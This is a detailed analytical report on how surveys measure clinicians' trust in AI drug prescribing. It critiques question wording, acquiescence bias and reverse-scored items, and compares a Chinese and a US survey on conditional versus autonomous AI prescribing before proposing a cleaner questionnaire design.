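Licensed therapists also seem to favour human advice, although the evidence is weaker. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, about 94 percent of them preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, regardless of who wrote it. The therapists had to guess the author, so some may have assumed that an expert wrote the advice they liked best.

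A useful comparison for drug advice specifies both the person and the task. For example, "compared with the dose your ward pharmacist would suggest" is much clearer than "compared with colleagues".

### Agreeing with a statement or answering a question

Most of the trust items in the previous section are statements that people agree or disagree with. This format can lead to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. In 1999, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10 percent, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

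Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, give three explanations for why people tend to agree with survey statements, each with some evidence. Some people agree out of politeness. Others assume the researchers believe the statement and defer to them. Still others take a shortcut by looking for reasons the statement might be true and stopping before they consider why it might be false.

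Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving opposite statements to random halves of a sample. For example, half the doctors might rate "The program usually suggests the right dose" and the other half "The program rarely suggests the right dose". Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with "usually" should roughly match the share disagreeing with "rarely". If 60 percent agree with the first statement but only 45 percent disagree with the second, some doctors are probably agreeing out of habit.

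The alternative is an item-specific question, which has answer options that fit its subject. For example, "How often does the program suggest the right dose?" could have options from "never" to "always". Saris and colleagues compared this format with agree/disagree statements in the European Social Survey, using questions that asked the public about doctors. Respondents in 14 countries first said how often doctors do certain things. About an hour later, random groups of respondents rated agree/disagree statements on the same subjects, worded with either "usually" or "rarely".

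The team then estimated each question's quality, the share of the variation in answers that reflects the opinion it is meant to measure. Quality is reliability (freedom from random error) multiplied by validity (freedom from distortion by the question format). For the statement that doctors usually discuss treatments with patients before deciding, reliability was 0.59 and validity 0.62, so quality was 0.37.

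| Subject | Item-specific | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Doctors discuss treatments before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Item-specific questions did far better on the first two subjects but poorly on the third, probably because patients don't know how often doctors hide things from them. Better answer options don't help when respondents don't know the answer, and doctors who have never used an autonomous prescribing system wouldn't know how often it makes mistakes if a survey asked them.

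The wider evidence is more mixed than these results. *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021), a review in a pharmacy research journal, covers 20 experiments comparing the formats. Three showed higher validity for item-specific questions, none showed higher validity for agree/disagree questions, and six found no consistent difference. Item-specific questions were more reliable in five studies and agree/disagree questions in two, with no difference in another two. Four studies found more acquiescence with agree/disagree questions, and four found no consistent difference.

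The experiments also tend to change several things at once. Dykema and colleagues point out that one of the questions about doctors switched from strength of agreement to frequency and also reversed the order of the options. They still recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, partly because these take fewer mental steps to answer. Given the statement "The program is extremely reliable", a doctor who thinks it is "pretty reliable" has to decide whether that is close enough to "extremely" to agree. Two doctors with the same opinion may therefore tick different answers. An item-specific question lets them choose a level of reliability directly, such as "very reliable" or "somewhat reliable".

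Clinicians may be less prone to acquiescence than the public, since acquiescence is more common among people with less education and a physician has little reason to defer to a researcher. But clinicians still have good reason to take shortcuts when they are busy. A pharmacist filling in a grid of 30 statements between prescriptions, for example, may tick "agree" all the way down the column.

Researchers sometimes use both item-specific questions and statements in one study. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians assessed breast images with an AI's help. For each image, they answered "How much do you trust the AI suggestion?", a sound item-specific question with five options from "not at all" to "completely". The questionnaire that followed paired the statement "I believe that the AI answers were accurate"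 with options from "not accurate" to "completely accurate", which do not fit a statement about belief. It also asked "How stressed, and annoyed were you?", which left no clear answer for a clinician who was annoyed but not stressed.

### Reverse-worded statements

Researchers who keep the agree/disagree format often word some statements in the opposite direction. On a five-point scale, they might pair "I trust the program" with "I do not trust the program" and subtract the answer to the negative statement from 6 before averaging. A doctor who agrees with everything would answer 4 to both, so the second answer becomes 2 and the average is a neutral 3.

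*A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that, in a personality questionnaire, equal numbers of positive and negative statements offset acquiescence (the tendency to agree regardless of content) in the total score. But if a doctor agrees equally with every statement in a balanced survey about an AI drug-recommendation tool, reverse-scoring the negative statements gives an average of 3 on a five-point scale, and that score doesn't show what the doctor thinks of the tool.

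Statistical models can partly separate opinion from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, a German study of how far people feel in control of their lives, found that a short scale measured a single construct once the model allowed for acquiescence. Acquiescence may also partly explain why the positive and negative statements in the Jian trust questionnaire formed separate groups. Models are less useful for scoring individuals, as *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* concludes.

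Reverse wording can also confuse the researchers. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, had 20 physicians in Brazil try a chatbot that answers questions from a hospital's antibiotic guide. The physicians rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Reported average |
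|---|---|
| The chatbot made them more confident in their choice of antibiotic | 5 |
| The chatbot made them more confident about how long to treat | 3 |
| "I do not trust the response given by the system" | 1 |

An average of 1 on the last statement means that the physicians strongly rejected it, so they trusted the chatbot about as much as the scale allows. Even if the team rounded the average, more than half must have chosen "strongly disagree". Yet Morales and colleagues write that distrust was "higher than expected", which is impossible for a score at the bottom of the scale, and they attribute the distrust to the chatbot's failure to retrieve some of the guidelines.

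The team may have reversed the answers before averaging them, in which case 1 would mean extreme distrust, but that would be hard to reconcile with the perfect 5 for confidence in choosing antibiotics. The 1 could also be a misprint. It is unclear from the paper whether the physicians trusted the chatbot, so the item is not good evidence either way. Asking "How much do you trust the system's answers?", with options from "not at all" to "completely", would have avoided the problem. The team also describes the average of 3 for treatment duration as agreement, although 3 is the midpoint.

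### Degrees of concern and numbers on a scale

According to the American Medical Association, 88 percent of physicians are "very, somewhat, or mildly concerned" about losing skills because of AI. A prescriber might worry, for example, about forgetting how to adjust doses for kidney disease after years of letting software do it.

A survey question can reasonably offer three degrees of concern, because concern starts at zero and only increases. Its options naturally run from "not at all" to "very". Agreement has an opposite, so a balanced agreement scale needs as many options for disagreement as for agreement. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, treats balance as an issue only for scales with two opposite ends, and even for those found mixed evidence on whether it affects the quality of answers.

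The 88 percent figure combines mild and serious concern, so it doesn't show how worried physicians were. Suppose 15 percent were very concerned, 30 percent somewhat concerned and 43 percent mildly concerned. The total would be 88 percent, but excluding mild concern would lower it to 45 percent. If those shares were instead 50, 30 and 8 percent, the total would still be 88 percent, but physicians would be far more worried.

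Some companies deliberately offer more positive than negative answer options. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a YouTube survey with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Answers to ordinary five-point questions tend to bunch at 4 and 5, and the extra positive options separate mild from strong approval. The same approach might suit a statement like "AI could support diagnostics", on which the Swiss doctors averaged 4.18. Adding up all four positive options and reporting that nearly everyone finds AI "good" would be misleading.

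An unclear numerical scale can also make results hard to compare. Rezaeian and colleagues describe their measure of clinicians' general trust in AI as a "5-point" scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 5 (complete trust), but 0 to 5 is six points. This may only be a mistake in the description. One of their main findings is that trust rose after clinicians used the system, from an average of 2.14 before the experiment to 3.03 with the first version of the AI. If the first figure comes from a scale of 0 to 5 and the second from a scale of 1 to 5, the two are not comparable. Rescaling 2.14 to a scale of 1 to 5 gives 2.71, which reduces the rise from 0.89 to about 0.3.

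### Question order and respectable answers

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of surveys about AI, warns that earlier questions can influence later answers. A doctor who has just answered five questions about fatal dosing errors may express less trust in a prescribing tool than one who has just answered five about paperwork. People may also repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. Saris and colleagues put about an hour between two versions of a question because earlier research suggested that people need at least 20 minutes to forget their first answer. A five-minute clinician survey is too short to separate similar questions by that long.

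The order of tasks can also affect responses. Rezaeian and colleagues showed every clinician four versions of the AI in the same order, from no explanation to the most detailed. Perceived accuracy was 0.25 points lower for the last version than for the first. The detailed explanations may have lowered it, but so may fatigue or the mistakes that clinicians had noticed by then. Randomizing the order for each clinician would have helped separate these causes.

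Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 214 university teachers, avoided direct questions such as "Are you ready to fully allow AI?" because they invite cautious answers, especially where institutions have no settled policy. Many hospitals also lack a settled policy. In the Swiss survey, only 6.6 percent of the eye doctors worked somewhere with official AI guidelines.

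In the same survey, 87.9 percent of the doctors said that they critically review AI results, but only 23.2 percent used AI for diagnostic decision support at least once a week. Some of the others may use it occasionally, but many of those who said they review AI results were probably giving a respectable answer about how a good doctor ought to behave, since they had few results to review.

Asking about other people can reduce this pressure. "How often do doctors in your department accept the suggested dose without checking it?" is easier to answer honestly than the same question about oneself. But it measures doctors' beliefs about what their colleagues do, which may be wrong.

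### Rewriting a question about drug advice

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors trust a new tool that suggests starting doses of amlodipine. A first draft of the survey might include the statement in the top row of this table, with options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each row below it fixes one fault.

| Change | New wording |
|---|---|
| First draft | "AI gives accurate drug advice and I would not hesitate to trust it." |
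| Ask about one thing | "I would not hesitate to trust AI drug advice." |
| Remove the negative | "I would trust AI drug advice." |
| Name the tool and the task | "I would trust the new program's suggested starting dose of amlodipine." |
| Say what trusting it involves | "I would prescribe the new program's suggested starting dose of amlodipine without checking it myself." |
| Replace agreement with fitting options | "For how many of your next 10 patients starting amlodipine would you prescribe the program's suggested dose without checking it yourself?" (0 to 10, or "I do not prescribe amlodipine") |

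A survey should begin with a short description of the tool, so that all the doctors have the same one in mind: "The program reads the patient's age, blood pressure, diagnoses and other medicines, and suggests a dose. You write the prescription."

The second row leaves out accuracy, which needs its own question: "Out of 100 starting doses that the program suggests, how many do you think a specialist would approve?" People tend to round their answers to multiples of five, but this loses little precision. The hospital can check the estimates by having specialists review 100 suggestions.

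Before sending out the survey, the hospital should ask a few doctors what they think each question means. Some may take "checking" to mean glancing at the screen, and others may take it to mean searching the patient's notes. The hospital should also put the two questions in random order, in case thinking about accuracy changes the answers about trust.

The new wording covers only one drug and one program, so the hospital would need another question for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is much harder to get right. A doctor may also answer "0" because it sounds responsible, and then accept the suggested dose when busy.

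## Two surveys on AI prescribing compared question by question

In June 2026, two research teams published surveys on AI prescribing, and their main results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues reported that 78 percent of 2,708 Chinese physicians were "receptive" to AI that prescribes drugs. LaRocco and colleagues reported that support among 136 US prescribers was 5 percent or lower for most kinds of AI prescribing. Support was highest, at 23.5 percent, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex medical problems.

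The two teams asked different questions, though. The Chinese physicians predicted when they would be ready to use an AI whose prescriptions they could veto, while the US clinicians said whether they supported an AI that prescribes without needing their approval. A doctor could expect to be ready by 2030 to approve amlodipine renewals filled in by an AI, but still oppose letting the AI send them to the pharmacy by itself. That doctor would count as receptive in the Chinese survey and opposed in the US one.

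### How each survey described AI prescribing

The Chinese questionnaire had 32 questions. Ten covered the physician's background and experience with AI, and five covered the future of AI in healthcare. One asked physicians to choose between an AI's efficacy and their own autonomy, and another asked where AI prescribing might be useful. Thirteen dealt with the technology, the hospital and the government. The last two asked when the hospital and the physician would be ready.

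Before answering, the physicians watched a 50-second video. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the survey's protocol, includes the script. In the video, an AI uses the patient's data to prescribe a drug, and the system carries out the prescription if the physician finds it "safe, reasonable, and economical". Physicians also heard that China's next Five-Year Plan would promote new uses of AI, and that AI prescribing might have risks but might also "unleash new productivity gains".

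All the respondents had therefore just seen a version of AI prescribing in which a physician reviews the prescription. In the video, the prescription goes out unless the physician vetoes it after reviewing it, whereas in the results paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a screen on which the physician clicks "Submit" to accept the prescription or "Void" to reject it. A doctor with 40 renewals waiting may find it easier to let a prescription go out than to approve it.

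The researchers had already tried this arrangement in transplant patients, in the trial mentioned at the start of this report. *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls their algorithm, daGOAT, a "conditional autonomous" agent. It predicts each patient's risk of the disease, and the risk determines the treatment. According to the trial's registry entry, *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* (Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital), moderate-risk patients took 2.5 milligrams of ruxolitinib, which suppresses the immune system, twice a day until at least the 60th day after the transplant. Low-risk patients received only the usual preventive drugs.

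Zhang and colleagues report that physicians' compliance with the AI's prescriptions was high. But these physicians were transplant specialists at the institute that had developed the algorithm, so their compliance is a poor guide to how a family doctor would react to an AI that renews amlodipine. The team ran the survey partly because it did not know whether physicians would accept such a system in more common situations.

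The US questionnaire had 18 questions: four on the clinician's background, five on experience with AI and general attitudes, three on when an AI should hand a case to a clinician, three on how it should display uncertainty, two on responsibility for harm, and one open question. It defined an AI agent as a system that "autonomously performs tasks by designing workflows with available tools", which gives the clinician no role. The questions that followed were about agents that prescribe "without requiring clinician sign-off".

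Even that phrase leaves some room for interpretation. In the later phases of the Utah pilot, for example, no one has to approve renewals, but physicians check at least some of them afterwards. A US respondent could have imagined this arrangement or one with no checks.

### The two headline questions

The table compares the questions behind the 78 percent and the 5 percent.

| | Chinese survey | US survey |
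|---|---|---|
| Wording | In how many years will you "become ready to use AI to prescribe a drug"? | Would you support or oppose AI agents as prescribers "without requiring clinician sign-off"? |
| What it measures | A forecast of one's own readiness | An opinion on a policy |
| Clinician's role | Reviews the prescription and can veto it | Does not have to approve it |
| Drugs and patients | Not specified | Refills and new prescriptions, low-risk and high-risk drugs, complex and non-complex patients |
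| Time | Up to five years ahead | Not specified |
| Answer options | Up to 1 year, 1.1 to 3, 3.1 to 5, 5.1 to 10, more than 10, never | Oppose, neutral, support |
| Answers in the headline | The first three | "Support" |

The researchers called the 2,117 physicians who expected to be ready within five years "receptive." Being ready could mean being willing, being trained, or having the software. A physician who dislikes AI prescribing might still forecast readiness because they expect the hospital to introduce it by 2029. The headline also groups physicians who would start next month with those who need almost five years.

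The forecast is still informative because physicians who firmly opposed AI prescribing could answer "never". At most 21.8 percent did, since that is the combined share for the last three options. Most of these physicians therefore did not rule out using an AI that they could overrule, though the survey does not show how many would welcome it.

The corresponding figure for hospitals is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that 82.1 percent of physicians expected their hospitals to be ready within five years, but the question in the protocol is whether *at least one* physician at the hospital, possibly the respondent, will be ready. One physician in a hospital of 500 would be enough. The team also discarded questionnaires in which physicians expected to be ready before anyone at their hospital was, so the hospital figure could not have been lower than the personal one.

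In the US survey, 32 of 136 respondents (23.5 percent) supported low-risk refills for non-complex patients, and 14 percent supported them for medically complex patients. For refills of high-risk drugs and for every type of new prescription, no more than about seven people were in favour and over 83 percent were opposed. Chance could shift the 23.5 percent by about seven points in either direction, far too little to explain the gap between the surveys.

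The US survey also didn't define "low-risk", so some clinicians may have thought of amlodipine and others of a skin cream. One respondent said even simple refills need a clinician because refill requests show how often a patient comes in and when the next visit is due. If an AI renewed amlodipine automatically, the doctor might not notice that nobody had measured the patient's blood pressure in two years.

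### Where AI should prescribe first

The Chinese physicians picked the situations in which they thought AI prescribing would be useful:

| Situation | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Standard treatment guidelines exist | 73.7% |
| The decision is whether to extend a current treatment | 55.2% |
| The decision depends on many variables | 44.2% |
| Waiting for a human decision could dangerously delay treatment | 24.4% |
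| Qualified staff are in short supply | 10.7% |
| None | 1.7% |

Both groups saw some promise in renewals. Extending a treatment was the second most popular choice in China (55.2 percent), and low-risk refills were the only category with more than marginal support in the United States (23.5 percent). But the two figures measure different opinions, because a physician can consider AI useful for renewals and still want to approve each one.

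The surveys differ more on complicated cases. Many Chinese physicians saw a large number of variables as a reason to use AI, while US support fell when the patient was medically complex. The clinician's role may explain this. Software that weighs 50 laboratory values is most helpful in hard cases if a doctor reviews every prescription, but without that review, an unnoticed error is most likely in those same cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that using AI for complex cases has to be conditional, because the physician must be competent to judge its recommendations.

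They are less convincing when they take the 10.7 percent who chose staff shortages as evidence that most physicians believe skilled doctors will remain indispensable. The physicians may well believe that, but the question was not about that. Someone who ticked guidelines and renewals may have found those uses more obvious. If the question limited the number of choices, as several others in the survey did, a physician may also have left out situations in which AI would be useful.

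### What the AI should offer and display

Zhang and colleagues asked physicians to rank five attributes of a prescribing AI from 1 (most important) to 5. Expediency (roughly, convenience and saved work) had an average rank of 1.9, and proven efficacy had an average of 2.0. Explainability (3.5), governance (3.7) and transparency about how developers built the model (3.8) ranked far lower.

A ranking shows only which attributes physicians would put first, so one of the five has to come last even if physicians consider them all essential. Transparency came last, yet 80.6 percent of physicians said they would need at least some technical details before deciding whether to adopt a model.

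The more specific answers are also more useful to a designer. On expediency, 60.7 percent wanted the AI built into their normal workflow, and 48.9 percent wanted it to shorten their hours without lowering the quality of care. On efficacy, 48.2 percent considered it important that developers use data from patients like their own. On explainability, 47.0 percent wanted the AI to give its reasons when it disagreed with them. This suggests that many physicians would want an explanation if the AI proposed stopping amlodipine, but do not need one with every routine renewal.

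LaRocco and colleagues asked what a clinician should see when an AI is too uncertain to prescribe and hands over the case, a step they call escalation. They did not ask for a ranking. They compared two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, for example when amlodipine and benazepril are both reasonable and the evidence does not favour either. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the AI has learned, for example when the patient has a rare kidney disease that hardly appears in its training data. The questionnaire described both situations without using these terms.

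| What the screen should show | Several drugs are defensible | Patient is rare in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drug options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The researchers had predicted this shift. They reasoned that an AI has no sound basis for advice about a patient unlike those it has learned from, and that showing a suggestion could cause automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Close to half of the clinicians, but not a majority, agreed that the AI should withhold its suggestion in such cases. Some respondents wrote that they wanted both the data and the options.

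The questionnaire may have enlarged the shift. Clinicians read both scenarios together and first answered a leading question, whether these were "meaningfully different situations that should change how you approach the review". About 60 percent said that the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, which gave them a reason to choose different screens afterwards. Showing each scenario to a random half of the sample would have avoided this problem. Still, the share choosing only clinical data tripled, and the leading question seems unlikely to have produced all of that increase.

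### Who sets the rules and who takes the blame

Neither group showed much support for leaving control to AI companies. The Chinese physicians could name several bodies that should help set standards for AI prescribing, and majorities named professional societies (75.2 percent), regulators (68.7 percent) and individual hospitals (67.9 percent). LaRocco and colleagues asked more narrowly who should decide how uncertain an AI has to be before it escalates a case. No single answer received a majority, but regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for AI companies.

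The survey team in China then asked who should be paid when an AI prescribes a drug, while the US team asked who is responsible when the drug harms the patient. In China, 54.4 percent named hospitals, 45.1 percent AI developers and 41.9 percent physicians. One US respondent connected payment with responsibility, writing that clinicians who take on liability "should be compensated".

For the questions on responsibility, LaRocco and colleagues described four versions of a case in which an AI issues a new prescription and the patient has a serious reaction. In two versions, the AI neither reported its confidence nor escalated the case. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. Within each pair, the AI had low confidence in one version and high confidence in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator,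 the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

In all four versions, respondents assigned more responsibility on average to organisations than to individuals. But the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, who always received the lowest rating, so it is lower than the clinician's own rating. The caption of the paper's bar chart notes an exception to the pattern when the AI escalates. The likely explanation is that in those versions respondents held the clinician about as responsible as the organisations, or more so, and the patient's low rating pulled the average down.

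The researchers also conclude that clinicians accept liability only when the AI is open about its uncertainty. The evidence for this is indirect, as they partly acknowledge. In the escalated cases, the clinician had also approved the prescription, which is a good reason to hold the clinician responsible whatever the AI displayed. Comparing the two escalated cases is cleaner because only the AI's confidence differed. Respondents assigned the clinician slightly less responsibility when the AI had been highly confident, a difference of 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. They were also rating "the overseeing clinician", not the liability they would accept themselves.

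### The 66 percent said to prefer conditional autonomy

According to the abstract of the Chinese paper, 66 percent of physicians indicated a preference for conditional over fully autonomous AI. No question offered them that choice. Physicians instead chose which of two statements mattered more to them:

- "A medical AI system is efficacious in delivering what it promises"
- "A medical AI system does not affect my autonomy as a physician"

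The second statement was chosen by 1,782 physicians, or 65.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues infer that these physicians would reject even a very effective AI if it intruded on their professional autonomy. The physicians should therefore prefer conditional autonomy, which leaves them the final decision, to an AI that prescribes alone.

This is a reasonable guess about the physicians who chose autonomy, but it counts the other 34.2 percent as having no such preference. A physician who puts efficacy first may also want a veto, because a doctor who checks prescriptions can catch the AI's mistakes. The true share who prefer conditional to full autonomy could therefore be well above 66 percent. It could also be lower for some prescriptions, because the statements are about any "medical AI system", and a physician who was thinking of robotic surgery might let software renew amlodipine on its own.

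The question is even less informative about whether physicians want conditionally autonomous AI. A physician who values their own autonomy might prefer an advisory tool, and an AI that fills in the whole form, with a "Submit" button underneath, could already feel intrusive. The readiness forecast is better evidence that physicians would accept a conditionally autonomous system, because they made the forecast after watching a video that described one.

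The forced choice indicates that about two in three physicians put their own autonomy ahead of an AI's efficacy when they cannot have both. It does not show how much efficacy they would give up, and accepting a fall from 95 to 94 correct doses in 100 is very different from accepting a fall to 60. The result also does not mean that they care little about efficacy, which came near the top of a ranking that did not include autonomy.

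### The 67 percent who would not permit AI prescribing without escalation

The US paper has a similar problem with a different question. LaRocco and colleagues described a "calibrated confidence-based escalation mechanism", which stops the AI and sends the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold. They asked to what extent this would affect respondents' willingness to permit AI agents to prescribe. There were four options:

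- "Not at all", followed by "I would permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it"
- "Very little"
- "Somewhat"
- "To a great extent", followed by "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it"

Ninety-one clinicians, or 67.4 percent of the 135 people who answered, chose the last option. The researchers had predicted that a majority would not support autonomous prescribing without such a mechanism, and they count the result as confirmation.

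A clinician who would not permit AI prescribing under any circumstances cannot accurately choose "Not at all", because that option permits the AI to prescribe. The last option is literally true for them, since rejecting AI prescribing altogether includes rejecting it without escalation. Such clinicians clearly took part. One wrote that AI agents "have NO ROLE in medicine", and LaRocco and colleagues report that a significant number of respondents expressed unequivocal opposition.

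The 91 clinicians could therefore include many or few who would accept an AI with escalation. The result would be 67.4 percent whether all 91 would accept it or only 11 would and the other 80 opposed AI prescribing in any form.

The earlier questions narrow this down only slightly. Over 83 percent of respondents opposed letting an AI issue new prescriptions for low-risk drugs without sign-off. Given the size of both groups, at least half of the sample must have opposed this and also chosen the strongest answer on escalation. Some of these respondents may have changed their minds when they learned that the AI would hand over uncertain cases, while others may have remained opposed.

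The answer supports the claim that most of these clinicians would not let an AI prescribe if it couldn't hand over uncertain cases, but not the abstract's further claim that the researchers' recommended features would lead more clinicians to adopt autonomous prescribing. The paper's conclusion is more careful, describing the features as "necessary but not sufficient". It adds that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing even with calibration. That may be true, but the survey had no question about whether they would support it with calibration.

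The answers may also reveal little about calibration. An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 prescriptions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. The questionnaire's definition explains escalation but not calibration. In the next question, respondents rated the safety of a "calibrated" and an "uncalibrated" agent relative to one that never escalates, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06.

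An average of 2.06 means clinicians rated the uncalibrated agent somewhat worse than one with no escalation at all. One possible reason is that a faulty safety mechanism can give people false confidence. But many respondents may have compared the two agents with each other, or taken "uncalibrated" to mean "without the mechanism". At one point the paper itself describes the second agent as having no such mechanism, which would make it identical to the comparison agent and the correct answer "about the same".

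### What else could explain the gap

Differences in wording could account for the entire gap between 78 percent and 5 percent, because the same doctor could give both answers. Neither team asked its respondents the other team's question, however, so no one knows how much of the gap wording does explain. There are several other candidates:

Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both warn that their results may not apply outside China. They cite an international survey of the public in which people in China and other emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in countries such as the United States. Doctors may differ from the public. Fear of liability, the dominant concern in the US comments, could also matter, but the Chinese survey had no question on it.

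**Sample.** The Chinese respondents were internists and surgeons, mostly at large hospitals. The US respondents came mainly from one university-associated health system, and a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Lack of exposure to AI probably doesn't explain the US result, because 86.0 percent of the US clinicians used AI in their work, and 85.3 percent of the Chinese physicians had experience with medical AI.

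**Setting.** The Chinese physicians answered in sessions at their hospitals, with researchers in the room, and the hospital administrations knew who attended. They had just heard that AI was a national priority. Although the researchers kept individual answers confidential, these conditions could make a favourable answer seem more respectable. The US clinicians answered anonymously online. LaRocco and colleagues suspect the opposite bias there, because people with strong objections may be keener to respond on such a polarising subject.

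The Chinese team collected answers from May to September 2025, before Utah announced its pilot. LaRocco and colleagues give no dates for their survey. If their respondents answered in 2026, they may have been thinking of a real and controversial programme, while the Chinese physicians were judging an idea from a video. LaRocco's respondents may also have used better AI by then, and these two influences could push the answers in opposite directions.

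The researchers' aims may have shaped the questions too. Shen and colleagues expected to find many receptive physicians and hoped to learn how to "nudge" the others. LaRocco and colleagues argue that safety requirements should limit an AI's autonomy. The Chinese video emphasized productivity, while the US questions emphasized the missing sign-off. Neither description is false, but each favors the result the researchers expected.

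### A questionnaire that could separate the causes

The existing surveys fill only two corners of the table that a fair comparison needs.

| Question | Chinese physicians | US prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Ready within five years to use an AI whose prescriptions a physician reviews | 78% | Unknown |
| Support AI for new low-risk prescriptions without clinician sign-off | Unknown | 5% or less |

Suppose researchers asked each group the other survey's question and found that 60 percent of US prescribers expected to be ready and 30 percent of Chinese physicians supported prescribing without sign-off. Changing the question would then change the result by 55 points in the United States and 48 in China. Changing the country would change it by 18 points on readiness and 25 on support. Wording would explain roughly 50 of the 73 points between the headline results, and differences between the groups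 would explain roughly 20.

The two questions differ in several ways, so a better questionnaire would change one thing at a time. It could begin by describing the amlodipine patient from the start of this report, who has run out of refills. Each clinician would then answer one of four versions, chosen at random.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Basic | "Would you support or oppose an AI renewing this prescription today, if a clinician approves each renewal?" |
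| No approval | "Would you support or oppose an AI renewing this prescription today, without a clinician approving each renewal?" |
| Later date | "Would you support or oppose an AI renewing this prescription five years from now, if a clinician approves each renewal?" |
| Forecast | "Within how many years will you be ready to use an AI that renews this prescription, if a clinician approves each renewal?" |

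Comparing the basic version with the one without approval would show how much the veto matters. Comparing the basic version with the one set at a later date would show how much of the Chinese figure could come from asking about the future. The difference between the last two versions would show whether clinicians who predict readiness within five years also support the idea.

Researchers would have to use the same procedure in both countries. They could recruit internists and surgeons from large teaching hospitals in the same months and have them answer anonymously online after reading the same short description of the AI. Independent translators should check that "ready" and "support" mean the same in Chinese and English. Any remaining gap between the countries' answers to the same version would reflect differences between the countries, such as their liability laws, or between the kinds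 of doctors who agreed to take part. To test the effect of the setting, researchers could randomly assign some hospitals to supervised sessions like those in the Chinese survey. Repeating the survey a year later would show whether opinions were changing.

Such a study would need many more people than the US survey had. Each version would need about 390 respondents to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent. Four versions in two countries would require about 3,100 respondents.

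Everyone could then answer one more question, which would replace both of the doubtful inferences: "What is the most independent AI you would accept for this renewal?" The options would be:

- No AI
- An AI that suggests a dose while I write the prescription
- An AI that fills in the prescription for my approval
- An AI that prescribes alone but sends me uncertain cases
- An AI that prescribes alone in every case

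The third option would directly measure support for conditional autonomy. The fourth would show how many clinicians would let an AI prescribe if it had an escalation mechanism, and the first three would identify those who would refuse even then. Asking the same question about a first warfarin prescription would show how many clinicians want more control when a wrong dose can cause serious bleeding.

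## What doctors and pharmacists report about trust, accuracy and oversight

The Chinese and US prescribing surveys are unusual because they covered an AI that fills in or issues prescriptions. Most researchers ask clinicians about "AI" in healthcare or pharmacy and include few or no questions about drug decisions. The results vary widely. In one survey, 82 percent of physicians trusted AI recommendations, while in another, only 7 percent of pharmacists thought they were likely to base a patient-care recommendation on a chatbot's answer. These figures hardly contradict each other because the questions were so different.

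### Trust in general, for certain patients and in one program

*Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhazmi, 2025) analysed 201 questionnaires that physicians in Saudi Arabia completed online between February and April 2025. Of these physicians, 165 (82.1 percent) trusted AI-based recommendations in clinical decision-making, including 49.3 percent who trusted them strongly and 32.8 percent who "somewhat partially" trusted them. The weaker option could describe a physician who trusts all AI a little or one who trusts a dose calculator completely and a chatbot not at all.

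In the same survey, 128 of the 201 physicians (63.7 percent) believed that AI will always require human oversight in clinical decisions, so at least 92 must have expressed both this belief and trust in AI. They may have understood trust as being willing to consider the AI's advice and then check it.

Only 52 physicians (25.9 percent) had used AI in the previous year, so at least 113 of the 165 who trusted it were not relying on recent experience. Yet 184 said they always discuss alternatives with patients before obtaining consent to use AI. At least 132 of them had not used AI in that year and were probably describing what a good physician would do.

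In the same months, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, mentioned earlier, examined how trust in AI varied with the patient's condition among 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. They trusted AI more for stable ward patients (75 percent) than for critically ill ones (44 percent). Trust was nearly as low for ward patients who were getting worse (47 percent) and just as low for emergency patients without a diagnosis. The differences among the three lower figures are small enough to be due to chance.

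The same people rated their trust in AI for all four types of patient, so differences between respondents cannot explain the drop. At least 18 of the 43 clinicians who trusted AI for a stable patient did not trust it for a patient in intensive care.

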